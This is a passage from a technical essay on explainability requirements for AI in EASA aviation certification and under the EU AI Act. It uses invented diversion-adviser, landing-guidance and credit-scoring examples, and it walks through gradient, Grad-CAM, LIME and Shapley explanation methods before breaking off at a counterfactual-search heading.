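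This is easier to accept at Level 2, where the system may already be acting, than at Level 1B, where the crew must still decide. A crew given no reasons can only obey the adviser or ignore it, so one short reason the crew can check at a glance is worth including whenever there is time to read it. EXP-19 still applies in an emergency, so the system cannot delay a warning that it is operating in unsafe conditions.

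### What NPA 2025-07 keeps, drops and rewords

NPA 2025-07 is a proposed rule rather than guidance. Its full title, given in the Czech aviation authority's notice *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), shows that it contains detailed specifications, acceptable means of compliance and guidance material. EASA could therefore come to formally accept the methods that the *Concept Paper* only "anticipates".

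The proposal keeps operational explainability. It appears in specification DS.AI.170 on human-centred design, according to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary on a website about drone rules. The same specification covers shared awareness of the situation, the division of tasks between people and AI, and error management. The *Concept Paper* covers these subjects under human factors.

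120magl links operational explainability to Article 13 of the AI Act, but Article 14, on human oversight, seems at least as relevant. Slides by EASA's David Waller connect the agency's ethics guidance to both articles. In *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, Waller also shows EASA moving the topics of interaction with AI from ethics to explainability and over-reliance from ethics to human factors.

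The names of the levels have changed. Ramco lists Level 1A as information augmentation and 1B as decision support. It describes 2A as directed automation, in which a person monitors every action, and 2B as supervised automation, in which a person monitors outcomes. The *Concept Paper* had distinguished 2A from 2B mainly by whether the system and the end user shared a goal and communicated about it. If Ramco's description is right, explanations at Level 2A would have to be timely enough for a person to follow each action, while at 2B they could focus on outcomes.

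According to 120magl, the proposal leaves out Level 3, which the *Concept Paper* at least outlined, along with systems whose failure could be catastrophic, systems that learn during operations, and hybrid AI with a high safety impact.

The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots, told Halldale that people must remain the only decision-makers and that rules should not give AI even limited authority in safety-critical work. This conflicts with EASA's Level 2, where the system can act by itself under supervision. The ECA also considers "black box" systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. Read strictly, this position could rule out most deep neural networks, whereas EASA would accept some opacity if the applicant controls the remaining risk.

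The pilots' other concern, raised by the ECA, is that a system at the edge of its operational design domain may stop giving answers, or invent solutions without telling the end user. Two existing objectives, EXP-18 and EXP-19, fit this concern well because they call for procedures and timely warnings.

CAE, which makes flight simulators and trains pilots, describes the proposal more favourably. Its regulatory team told Halldale that the requirements do not depend on a particular technology and are meant to make systems meet safety expectations by design.

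Proposed Issue 03 of the *Concept Paper*, the June 2026 draft guidance, adds a Level 0 for systems that process information in the background. EASA says these systems do not interact directly with an end user, so they would need no operational explanation. For Level 3, mefby reports that either a remote person intervenes when the system sends an alert or a separate automated system supervises it. A remote supervisor would need an explanation that makes sense to someone who was not following events before the alert.

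### A diversion adviser at three moments

Similar products are already in development. AVweb describes FOR-DEC AI, a cockpit system from the Spanish company Kairós Aeroespacial that helps crews compare options and identify uncertainty. The adviser in this example and all its figures are invented. It uses a neural network to rank airports, and the crew decide what to do and fly the aircraft, which puts it at Level 1B.

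At 14:00, an airliner is 70 minutes from its destination, Northport, and 45 minutes from Westhaven. It has 5,900 kg of fuel and burns 40 kg a minute. If it turns towards Westhaven at once, it will land with 4,100 kg. If it continues for 20 minutes before turning, Westhaven will be 55 minutes away and the aircraft will land there with 2,900 kg, the airline's minimum. The crew can't try Northport first, because they would have 3,100 kg left there and would need 3,800 kg to reach Westhaven.

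With twenty minutes to decide, the screen shows this:

For example, a cockpit display could recommend diverting to Westhaven and show that the pilot must decide by 14:20. It would state that the aim is the largest safety margin on landing, which takes priority over cost and passenger connections. It would then compare the airports. At Northport, the forecast issued at 13:30 gives a crosswind of 38 knots at 15:10, with an 85% chance of exceeding the pilot's limit of 33 knots. Midfield's runway is closed until 18:00, according to an airport notice issued at 13:40. Westhaven has a forecast crosswind of 12 knots, and the aircraft would land there with 4,100 kg of fuel if it turned now, or 2,900 kg, the company minimum, if it turned at 14:20. The display would also show that the recommendation would change to continuing if the forecast crosswind at Northport fell to 28 knots. It would confirm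 that all inputs are within tested conditions and let the pilot select an airport for details.

The screen has about 110 words, which take nearly half a minute to read at 240 words a minute. That is reasonable here, and the crew still have time to request a newer forecast.

At 14:06, before they have decided, a controller tells them that storms are about to block the route to Westhaven. They have thirty seconds to answer. The screen changes to:

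> Turn to Westhaven now.
>
> Northport crosswind 38, limit 33.

The crew already know about Midfield and the fuel. If the weather data were too old to support a recommendation, the screen would show "No recommendation: weather data out of date", and the crew would follow the procedure from their training. If the crew had only a few seconds, even the line about the crosswind could come later.

After landing, the crew can open a longer account:

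> At 14:00 and 14:06, the adviser ranked Westhaven first and Northport second. The forecast crosswind at Northport affected the ranking most, followed by the fuel margin. You turned at 14:06 and landed at 14:54 with 3,700 kg of fuel. The adviser had predicted 14:53 and 3,800 kg. At 15:10 the crosswind at Northport was 31 knots, within your limit. The adviser had estimated a 15% chance that it would be within the limit.

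The crew need the last two sentences of this account because they show that the diversion may have been unnecessary, though a designer who wanted the account to reinforce trust might leave them out. The two sentences do not show that the adviser was wrong, since about 15 in 100 such forecasts should turn out this way. The crew would need results from many flights to judge whether the 85% was realistic.

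| Objective | Twenty minutes | Thirty seconds | After landing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXP-10, need | The crew have to compare airports | The crew have to decide whether to turn | The crew want to learn when to rely on the adviser |
| EXP-11, clarity | Each forecast or estimate has a unit and a time where needed | Nine words, though pilots must know that the figures are in knots | The account separates predictions from results |
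| EXP-12, relevance | The crew can check the wind, closure and fuel elsewhere | The crew can check one decisive fact | The crew can compare the forecast with the outcome |
| EXP-13 and EXP-14, detail | Main reasons first, with more behind each airport | The adviser shortens the text automatically | Longest version, including the order of importance |
| EXP-15, timing | With the recommendation | One reason now and the rest later | When the crew have finished flying |
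| EXP-16, requests | The crew can select an airport | The crew can reopen the longer screen | The account needs a link to the full inputs |
| EXP-17, validity | Unproven | Unproven | Unproven |
| EXP-18, procedures | Training must cover what to do with an 85% estimate | Training must cover "No recommendation" | The crew can report a procedure that did not work |
| EXP-19, unsafe conditions | The screen confirms that the inputs are within tested conditions | A warning replaces the recommendation | Too late to help on this flight |

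### The missing test for validity

EXP-17 calls for a valid explanation of each output that is relevant to the end user's task. It doesn't define "valid", and EASA suggests no means of compliance. EASA suggests none for EXP-10, EXP-18 and EXP-19 either, but it is fairly clear what evidence would satisfy them, such as a training syllabus or a warning that appears in time.

The explanation on the twenty-minute screen could show every external fact correctly and still be invalid. If the network learned from the airline's past diversions, and crews had often chosen Westhaven because the airline has engineers there, it might rank Westhaven first in almost any weather. The 38-knot forecast for Northport would be correct, but it wouldn't be the reason for the ranking, so the explanation would lack faithfulness. On another day, the crew might accept Westhaven despite a strong crosswind there because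 they believe that the adviser has taken the wind into account.

Pilots in a simulator would probably not notice the problem. They can judge whether an explanation is clear, relevant and well timed, but a false one could be all three. The applicant can look for the fault by changing the inputs. According to the screen, the adviser would recommend continuing if the forecast at Northport fell to 28 knots. If the network still selects Westhaven with that forecast, the explanation is false. A correct result would support only this one claim, so the applicant would need many such tests across the operational design domain.

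EASA admits in the *Concept Paper* that current AI may not yet meet some of the objectives, and it plans to add methods as research, certification projects and industry standards develop. That is a fair reason to leave the methods open in guidance, but a specification that left them open would be much harder to apply, because an applicant would not know when it had done enough and two certifiers could reasonably ask for different evidence. A method would fit best in the acceptable means of compliance that accompany the final specifications.

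Until one exists, an applicant can propose its own definition of validity and its own tests to EASA early in the project. It can also design the system so that less of the explanation needs testing. For example, a hand-written rule could remove every airport with a closed runway or a forecast crosswind above the limit, and the network would rank only the rest. The message "Midfield: runway closed" would then be valid by design, because it states the actual reason the rule removed the airport. Here the rule would leave only Westhaven, so the network's ranking could not affect the result. If several airports passed, the network would still choose between them, and the applicant would have to show that the explanations for that choice were true.

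## What certifiers, authorities and accident investigators need

With ordinary software, certifiers and accident investigators can use documents that link each requirement to the code that fulfils it. A neural network has no such link, so EASA asks applicants for learning assurance and for development and post-operations explainability.

### How certifiers approve ordinary software

Developers of airborne software normally follow DO-178C, an industry standard whose European edition is ED-12C. Suppose a landing system must warn the crew when the aircraft is more than 30 metres to the left or right of its correct path. Engineers break this requirement down until one small piece of code compares the offset with 30 and turns on the warning. They record the links between requirements and code in both directions, to show that every requirement has been implemented and that every piece of code serves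 a requirement.

Engineers write tests from the requirements and measure which parts of the code the tests run. If a line never runs, a test or requirement may be missing, or the line may do something that nobody asked for. This measurement, called structural coverage, is one of the main ways to catch unintended behaviour before approval.

### Why learned weights break the link

EASA's *Concept Paper* includes a worked case on a visual landing guidance system for small aircraft, which the agency studied with the Swiss company Daedalean. A camera films the view ahead in daylight and clear weather. A neural network marks the corners of the runway in each image and estimates the probability that the image contains a runway. Conventional software then works out the aircraft's position and shows the pilot any deviation from the correct approach path. The test results and other figures given below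 for this system are invented.

The applicant can require the network to place the corners within two pixels of their true position in 99.5% of images. But that requirement applies to the network as a whole, and nobody can identify which weights fulfil one part of it. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), the low-level design step between requirements and code breaks down because the requirements document specifies neither the training process nor the weights.

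Structural coverage also fails to reveal unintended behaviour in neural networks. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, a comparison of European and US practice, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test image can achieve 100% coverage.

A network that no longer changes after training normally gives the same output for the same input, so *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* is misleading when it also cites a lack of determinism as a cause. The problem is that engineers have no reason, traceable to the design, to expect the right output for an image they have not tried.

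### Learning assurance, step by step

Learning assurance has to show that the trained model meets its requirements, generalises (works on inputs it has not seen) and is robust (copes with disturbances such as a noisy image). Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, which goes down from requirements to code and back up through testing. EASA and Daedalean extended it to a W. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, describe its steps, which would look like this for the landing system:

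1. Engineers set requirements for the network, such as the two-pixel limit, and define its operational design domain.
2. They collect images, label the runway corners, and divide the images into training, validation and test sets.
3. They choose the types of network to try, the measures of success and the rules for selecting a model.
4. They train several networks, compare them on the validation images and select the best.
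5. They run the selected network on the test images to estimate how well it generalises and to find out where it fails.
6. They convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer.
7. They check its accuracy again on that computer, along with its speed and memory use.
8. They carry out an independent check that the data met the requirements and that the team used it correctly throughout.
9. They verify the requirements for the landing system as a whole.

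The operational design domain in the first step has to be more detailed than a description of where the aircraft will fly. "Daylight landings on paved runways" might be enough for the whole system, but the network's domain needs ranges for variables such as the height of the sun and the distance to the runway. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2025) note in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that EASA sets objectives for this work without specifying tools or methods.

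The fifth step can easily give inflated results. NASA researcher Guillaume Brat explains in *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance* that neighbouring video frames are almost identical, so if one is in the training set and the next is in the test set, the network has practically been trained on the test image. Brat's team assigned whole blocks of video to one set or the other and cut the edges off the test blocks. They also built a series of test sets increasingly different from the training images, to see where performance began to fall.

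The sixth step can change the network's behaviour. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) describes the developers' resulting duty to show that the version on the aircraft keeps the trained model's properties, or to correct it. If the landing system's image is 512 pixels wide and covers 60 degrees, one pixel near the centre corresponds to about 4.5 metres at two kilometres. Rounding the weights to save memory could therefore shift the runway's apparent position by several metres.

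EASA acknowledges that even a complete W-shaped process may not make the inner design of a neural network transparent enough. EASA's objectives EXP-01 to EXP-09 are meant to help address this limitation.

### The nine objectives

EASA expects these objectives to apply at every AI level, with adjustments mainly for how critical the system is to safety.

| Objective | What the applicant should do | Possible evidence for the landing system |
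|---|---|---|
| EXP-01 | List the people other than end users who need explanations, with their roles and expertise | A list of developers, certifiers, maintenance engineers and safety investigators, which notes who has no training in machine learning |
| EXP-02 | Describe what each of them needs | Developers need to know whether the network relies on the runway or on its surroundings |
| EXP-03 | Choose and document methods that meet these needs | Pictures of the features that most strongly activate the network, and heatmaps for a sample of outputs |
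| EXP-04 | Make the system indicate its confidence in its output | When it reports 95% confidence, the corners are within two pixels in about 95% of test images |
| EXP-05 | Monitor whether inputs stay within the operational design domain | The monitor detects fog, darkness and a dirty lens in tests |
| EXP-06 | Monitor whether outputs stay within performance limits | A check rejects four corners that could not belong to a runway |
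| EXP-07 | Monitor whether confidence stays within its limits | The guidance disappears when confidence falls below the approved level |
| EXP-08 | Record the results of these three monitors | A sample recording contains every alert and its time |
| EXP-09 | Provide the means to record and retrieve the data that explains the system's behaviour | Engineers who were not on a test flight reconstruct it from the recording |

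For EXP-02, EASA suggests that explanations should at least strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, help detect remaining bias, and provide evidence that there is no unintended behaviour. Accuracy figures can easily fail to reveal such bias or behaviour.

EXP-03 distinguishes item-level explanations, which are global and concern the model itself, from output-level explanations, which are local. For image networks, EASA's item-level examples include visualising the network's filters and finding the inputs that activate it most. At output level, EASA mentions saliency maps, which are heatmaps showing which parts of an image matter most to an output. EASA calls these examples illustrative and expects better techniques to emerge, so an applicant still has to justify its choice of technique.

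EXP-05 covers the distribution of the inputs as well as their range. Suppose the landing system misplaces the corners in 0.2% of images in full daylight and 2% when the sun is low. If 5% of the test images have a low sun, the overall error rate is 0.29%. A flying school that makes 60% of its landings in the evening, when the sun is low, would have an error rate of 1.28%, more than four times higher, although every landing is within the approved range. A monitor that examines one image at a time cannot detect this, so someone has to compare records from many flights with the original assumptions.

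### What to record, and for whom

EASA distinguishes three uses of recorded data. The organisation that operates the system needs the data to monitor safety, for example to check whether pilots keep following the guidance after a warning. The applicant needs it to assess the system continuously and notice changes like the flying school's evening landings. Safety investigators need it to reconstruct an accident or serious incident. Under international rules, the purpose of their investigation is to prevent future accidents and incidents, not to assign blame.

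For the first two uses, the data should show the nature, time and severity of each deviation from expected behaviour, the sequence of inputs and outputs, and trends over longer periods. Neither use requires a crash-protected recorder.

The data for investigators must also show when communication between the system and the end user broke down, which may require voice recordings or images of the controls. On an aircraft, the memory must survive a crash and keep the data for a long time without power. Investigators also need help finding the memory and tools to read it.

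For the landing system, the most useful record is probably the exact image the network received. If investigators also have the exact version of the network, they can rerun it on that image and see whether it makes the same mistake. They can then remove a patch of glare from the image and see whether the mistake disappears. They could not run this experiment with a heatmap saved during the flight.

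Recording the network's input at twenty greyscale images a second, each 512 by 512 pixels, takes about 19 gigabytes an hour without compression. Compression that discards detail could change the network's output, so the applicant should check that replaying the compressed images still gives the original result. The applicant should also archive every version of the network that has flown.

### Limits by assurance level

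In aviation, the amount of evidence required depends on how serious a failure would be. For aircraft, development assurance levels (DAL) run from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. Air traffic management uses software assurance levels (SWAL) and assurance levels (AL), and level 1 is the most demanding on both scales.

EASA said in its 2024 *Concept Paper* that it would initially accept AI only at the less critical levels, because it had little operational experience and no agreed methods for some of the hardest objectives. The draft joint standard ED-324/ARP6983 sets slightly different limits, according to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

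| Scale | Highest level EASA would accept in 2024 | Highest level in the draft standard |
|---|---|---|
| DAL (aircraft) | C | C |
| SWAL (air traffic management) | 3 | 2 |
| AL (air traffic management) | 4 | 3 |

An air traffic control tool at SWAL 2 could therefore follow the joint standard and still exceed EASA's limit. That limit applies to supervised learning, where the training examples come with correct answers. For unsupervised learning, EASA sets stricter limits of DAL D, SWAL 4 and AL 5. EASA also doesn't allow designers to give one part of a system a lower level because another part backs it up, which is a common way to ease the requirements.

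These limits matter a great deal for landing aids. In EASA's case, the pilot flies in clear weather and can compare the guidance with the view outside. An airliner's crew in thick cloud could not do that, and wrong guidance might cause a fatal accident. A system for use in cloud would probably need level A or B, so a good explanation would not be enough to get it accepted.

### What has changed since the 2024 guidance

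EASA already applies its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, without waiting for final rules. Its NPA 2025-07 would turn this approach into specifications that respond to Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act. According to Halldale, the amount of assurance would depend on the system's authority as well as its effect on safety. If the proposal excludes only catastrophic failures on grounds of severity, it is more permissive than the 2024 limits, because level B covers failures one step below catastrophic.

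Most of the nine objectives have a counterpart in Section 2 of the Act. Article 12, on record-keeping, resembles EXP-08 and EXP-09. Article 14, on human oversight, corresponds to the objectives on confidence indication and monitors, and Article 15 corresponds to those on performance limits. But no article there expressly requires methods that explain the model itself, as EXP-03 does. EASA could therefore weaken or drop that objective without contradicting the Act.

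EUROCAE, which develops European standards for aviation equipment, is writing the standard ED-324/ARP6983 with the US-based SAE, through their respective groups WG-114 and G-34. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), a paper on hardware for neural networks, expects regulators to recognise the standard as a means of compliance. The standard covers only models that learn from labelled examples before use and do not change afterwards. Engineers have begun to try its process, for example on a network described in *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026).

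The first SAE ballot on the draft produced about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committees planned to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists a target of 31 December 2026. The draft concentrates on learning assurance. Its first issue excludes human factors, which EUROCAE plans to cover in a separate report. Applicants will therefore still need EASA's guidance on explanations for pilots.

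The *MLEAP Final Report* (2024) presents the results of MLEAP, EASA's research project on approving machine learning. It appeared two months after the *Concept Paper*, which relies on the project to fill gaps in its methods. EASA says MLEAP produced practical methods and tools for testing generalisation, data completeness and robustness. Explainability is not on that list, so EXP-03 has less research behind it than the learning assurance objectives.

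According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA writes general guidance first, while the FAA starts with individual projects and agrees on suitable evidence for each. The FAA's 2024 roadmap tells applicants not to treat AI as a person, because designers and developers remain accountable. Applicants will have to show that the system's decisions trace back to requirements and that people can either understand or oversee them, which could allow a system that nobody can fully explain if people can oversee its decisions.

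The FAA's best-known project is a neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes, replacing an algorithm that needs much more computing power. The network is only at level D because the pilot makes the decision. Collins described the network and its operating conditions, the training data and process, and the test results. The FAA agreed that such evidence could satisfy its requirements. Bezzecchi and colleagues mention no separate method for explaining the network's recommendations.

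### What authorities can see under the AI Act

The bank's credit model instead falls under the AI Act's own rules on evidence. Under Annex IV, the bank's technical documentation must describe the general logic of the system and its algorithms, the main design choices and assumptions, what the model optimises for, and the relevance of its different parameters. It must also describe the origin and preparation of the data, include signed and dated test reports, and assess the technical measures that help deployers interpret the output. Article 18 requires providers to keep this documentation for ten years.

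Annex IV resembles learning assurance but requires less. The bank must describe the system's "general logic", which takes far less detail than accounting for every weight, and it does not have to show that it used any particular method to look for unintended behaviour.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and help the provider and deployer monitor the system. The Act lists minimum log contents, such as the input data that led to a match, only for remote biometric identification. The bank could therefore record the time and score for each customer but not the 30 inputs. It would be wiser to store the inputs, the model version and any change the reviewer made, because nobody could recalculate a disputed score without them. The Act's minimum retention period of six months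 may also be too short for a customer who complains the following year.

Before the bank uses a new model, it must complete a conformity assessment, which Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act defines as demonstrating whether the system meets the Section 2 requirements. For credit scoring, the bank does this itself under a procedure called internal control, checking its quality management system, technical documentation and development process. No outsider has to read the documentation before the first customer receives a score, whereas EASA must approve the landing system before it can fly.

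A provider of biometric systems can choose internal control if it has fully applied harmonised standards, and otherwise needs a notified body. Under Annex VII, notified bodies can obtain the training and test data where relevant and necessary, and can run their own tests if the provider's tests do not satisfy them. If all other reasonable means have failed, they can ask for the trained model and its parameters.

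Market surveillance authorities have access to the documentation and to the training, validation and test data, as far as they need it. Under Article 74(13), they can also ask for the source code, but only if they need it to assess compliance and if tests and audits based on the documentation and data have proved insufficient.

An authority examining a neural network may need to ask for its weights rather than its source code. The bank's code would show how to multiply and add, but what the model has learned is in its 86,801 weights and constants. Annex VII mentions such parameters, but Article 74 does not. The EU's general market surveillance regulation probably fills this gap, because it lets authorities demand technical data and access to embedded software. An authority with both the weights and the logs could rerun a disputed decision with one input changed, as an accident investigator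 does.

If a high-risk system causes a serious incident, Article 73 requires the provider to investigate. The provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. A bank that retrained a faulty model and deleted the old version without first informing the authorities could breach this rule.

### Can verified performance replace an explanation?

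Some engineers think that good test results and monitoring make an explanation of the model unnecessary. People on board need the runway to be where the system shows it, and the system's errors can be measured, whereas an explanation may be false. The presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE comes close to this view, describing safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". Even *Explainable AI* (2026), which recommends explanations for certification and compares them to inspecting a structure, concedes that a perfect model would not need one because it would never fail.

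*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) argues that no finite set of tests can certify correct behaviour across a large input space. EASA suggests dividing the operational design domain into small blocks and checking each one, but *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) points out that this gets harder as the number of dimensions grows. If the landing system's domain has eight parameters and engineers divide each into ten intervals, there are 100 million blocks. Half a million test images would cover at most 0.5% of them.

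Rare failures are also hard to measure. Suppose the safety assessment allows dangerously wrong guidance on one approach in 100,000, and the system completes 10,000 independent test approaches without any. When no failures occur, the upper limit on the failure rate, with 95% confidence, is about three divided by the number of tests. The true rate could be as high as 3 in 10,000, which is 30 times the allowed rate. To show at the same confidence that the system meets the requirement, the applicant would need about 300,000 approaches without a dangerous error.

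Monitoring could close this gap. If a monitor catches 99% of dangerous errors, the upper limit for undetected ones falls to 3 in a million, well within the target. But to show that the monitor is this good, the applicant would have to test it on about 300 dangerous errors, and it would have to catch them all. The 10,000 test approaches produced none, so engineers would have to cause errors deliberately, for example by covering part of the lens, and then argue that real errors will look similar. That argument is hard to make without some idea of what the network relies on.

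Formal verification can also cover untested inputs, by proving mathematically that a network has a certain property for every input in a region. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* reports that a program called Reluplex proved ten such properties for early neural networks in ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones. These networks have only a few inputs, such as the other aircraft's distance and direction, so engineers can state precisely what should happen. It is harder to state such properties for a network that detects runways in images, because nobody can define "every image that contains a runway" in terms of pixels.

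Substitution therefore works best when engineers already have the right answer for every input. Werner and colleagues describe a "safety net" for the related system ACAS X, whose neural network compresses a large table of precalculated advice. The safety net ensures the compressed data stays correct, so a certifier has little need to know how the network works. The Collins altitude network also has an older algorithm as a reference, but the landing system has no comparable reference for a runway that is new to it.

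### Testing EASA's answer

EASA holds that learning assurance and explainability support each other. Its *Concept Paper* calls learning assurance a prerequisite for explainability, which is "impractical" without it, and adds that explanation methods in turn support learning assurance. EASA's 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific authorities likewise advises against treating assurance, explainability and human oversight as separate checklists.

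Suppose the landing system passes all 10,000 test approaches. The engineers then examine heatmaps for 400 images and see that the network finds the near end of the runway mainly from the boundary between grass and pavement. The painted markings that show where the landing area begins hardly affect its estimate.

On most runways, the landing area begins close to the start of the pavement. But some have a displaced threshold, so the landing area begins much further along, often because of obstacles on the approach. None of the test airports had a displaced threshold, and the operational design domain didn't list this feature. The engineers now film approaches to 40 such runways. On 31 of them, the network places the start of the landing area about 300 metres too early. On a normal three-degree approach, its guidance would bring the aircraft in about 16 metres too low over any obstacles.

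The original tests missed this fault because they covered only conditions someone had thought of. The input monitor would have missed it too, since the light, distance and visibility were all normal. The heatmaps showed the engineers where to look, but the new tests were needed to confirm what the heatmaps suggested. This supports EASA's view that the two kinds of evidence are stronger together.

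An experienced pilot might have found the gap by reading the list of operating conditions, which would have taken less effort than making heatmaps. Heatmaps can also mislead. If they had highlighted the painted markings only because white paint stands out, the engineers might have felt reassured and never filmed the other runways. Heatmaps of ordinary images may also not show a fault that only an unusual object triggers.

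EASA's word "prerequisite" is right for certifiers, because an explanation of a model with unknown performance gives them no reason to approve it. But developers can learn from explanations much earlier, as they would have done here if they had made the heatmaps before the main tests. A certifier who receives heatmaps should ask which new tests they led to and what those tests found. If the applicant ran none, the heatmaps are weak evidence that the network is safe.

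## Choosing a method for a deep model

Anyone who has to produce an explanation should start from what its reader wants to know. Heatmaps helped the landing system's engineers, who wanted to know which parts of an image the network relied on. The bank's customer wants to know what to change, which a heatmap would not show.

Cima and colleagues expect local explanations to be useful to every audience in aviation, and global explanations to be useful to all of them except pilots and other operators.

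Access to the model also limits the choice. Gradients, Grad-CAM and concept methods use a network's internal values, so normally only the provider can run them. LIME, SHAP and counterfactual search require only submitting inputs and reading outputs. An airline that buys a CV-screening tool could use these three methods itself if the provider lets it submit enough altered CVs.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

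A gradient gives a slope for each input, which is the rate at which the output changes when that input increases slightly and the others stay the same. Gradient saliency makes a heatmap by colouring each pixel according to the size of its slope. One forward and one backward run through the network produce all the slopes, even for the 262,144 pixels of the landing system's image.

Slopes only describe the effect of very small changes. Suppose a credit model adds 0.05 to the risk for each of the first three missed payments and nothing for any after that. For a customer with five missed payments, the slope is zero, although those payments may be why the customer was refused credit.

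Integrated gradients avoids this problem by comparing the actual input with a baseline, such as a customer with no missed payments. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, averages the slopes on the way, and multiplies the average by the distance travelled:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(b + t(x − b)) / ∂xᵢ] dt

Here F is the model's output, x is the actual input, b is the baseline, and t runs from 0 to 1 along the line. For the customer with five missed payments, the slope is 0.05 for the first three-fifths of the line and zero afterwards. The average slope is 0.03, and five times 0.03 is 0.15, which is the amount the missed payments added. The contributions of all the inputs always add up to F(x) − F(b).

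In practice, a computer replaces the integral with an average over perhaps 50 points, so the method takes about 50 times as much computation as a single gradient. The result also depends on the baseline. Engineers often use a black image, but then a black pixel gets a contribution of zero because xᵢ − bᵢ is zero, and dark asphalt could look unimportant for that reason alone.

### Grad-CAM

Most image networks slide small filters over the picture and produce a stack of maps, each of which records where one pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the maps from a late layer, usually the last one of this kind. It works out how strongly each map affects the chosen output by averaging the slopes over the map, and uses these averages as weights:

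heatmap = max(0, a₁M₁ + a₂M₂ + … )

M₁ is the first map and a₁ is its average slope. Grad-CAM takes as little computation as a single gradient, and its heatmaps are usually less speckled, but they are coarse. If the landing system's last maps have 16 by 16 cells, each cell is 32 pixels wide, or about 144 metres at a distance of two kilometres, which is much wider than a runway. Grad-CAM could show that the network relies on the area around the runway and not on the sky, but at that distance it could not separate the painted markings from the edge of the pavement.

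The formula also sets negative values to zero, because Grad-CAM was designed to show evidence in favour of a category such as "dog". The landing network outputs positions, so a negative value moves a corner one way and a positive value the other, and engineers should keep both.

All these heatmaps show where the important pixels are but not what the network does with them. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) gives the example of a dog photograph whose heatmap for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as its heatmap for "transverse flute". She criticises researchers for showing heatmaps only for the correct answer, which hides this problem. A certifier can ask to see heatmaps for wrong answers too.

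### LIME

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one case:

1. The software makes a few thousand altered copies of the customer's record.
2. It runs each copy through the model.
3. It gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
4. It fits a short weighted sum to the results and reports the weight of each input.

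For images the software blanks out patches, and for text it deletes words.

The bank's four risks show how the method can go wrong. The model gives a risk of 0.70 for the customer, who has a short job history (A) and a high card balance (B). The risk is 0.20 without the high balance, 0.30 without the short job history, and 0.10 with neither. If all four records count equally, the best-fitting formula is 0.025 + 0.25A + 0.35B. For a customer with only the short job history, the formula gives a risk of 0.275, above the bank's limit of 0.25, but the model gives 0.20 and approves the loan.

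Suppose the analyst instead gives a tenth of the original record's weight to records that differ from it in one fact, and a hundredth to the record that differs in both. The new formula gives 0.22, which is on the right side of the limit. The analyst's choice of weights can therefore reverse the advice for the same model and customer. Random sampling adds further variation when there are many inputs. Anyone who uses LIME should report how well the formula fits and whether other weights change the conclusion.

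### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint profit among the people who earned it. Here they divide the difference between two risks among the inputs. The calculation starts with a customer to whom neither of the two facts applies and whose risk is 0.10. It then adds the facts one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the risk.

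| Order | Short job history adds | High card balance adds |
|---|---|---|
| Job history first | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 | 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50 |
| Card balance first | 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.35 |

The two shares add up to 0.60, the difference between 0.70 and 0.10. The general formula for n inputs is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

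The sum runs over every set S of inputs that does not contain input i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The term v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have the customer's values and the rest have baseline values. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs, this proportion is one half for each S.

Calculating exact Shapley values for a bank's model with 30 inputs would require about 1.07 billion sets of inputs. SHAP is a family of methods that makes the calculation practical. Its general-purpose version works like LIME but uses weights that make the results approximate Shapley values. A faster version gives exact results for models made of decision trees.

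The shares here also depend on the baseline. Suppose the bank uses its average customer as the baseline, 30% of its customers have a short job history, 20% have a high card balance, and the two facts are unrelated. The starting risk is then 0.188, and the shares fall to about 0.20 and 0.32. Mixing one customer's values with another's can also produce impossible records, such as a 20-year-old with 15 years in the same job, and the model's output for those records means very little.

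Even when the shares are correct, the customer cannot work out from them what to change. Paying off the cards would lower the risk from 0.70 to 0.20, but subtracting the card balance's share from 0.70 gives 0.35. The subtraction gives too high a figure because the Shapley calculation assigns each fact only half of their combined effect of 0.30, while removing either fact removes all of it.

A second model makes the problem clearer. Its formula is 0.10 + 0.25A + 0.35B, with no combined effect.

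| | Bank's model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's risk | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Shapley values for A and B | 0.25 and 0.35 | 0.25 and 0.35 |
| Risk with a lower card balance | 0.20 (approve) | 0.35 (refuse) |
| Risk with a longer job history | 0.30 (refuse) | 0.45 (refuse) |

The shares are identical for both models, but a lower card balance reverses the refusal in only one of them. A customer who receives only the shares cannot tell which model they are dealing with. Shapley values are more useful to the bank's developers, who can average their sizes over thousands of customers to see which inputs the model relies on most and whether any looks like a stand-in for age or sex.

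### Counterfactual search

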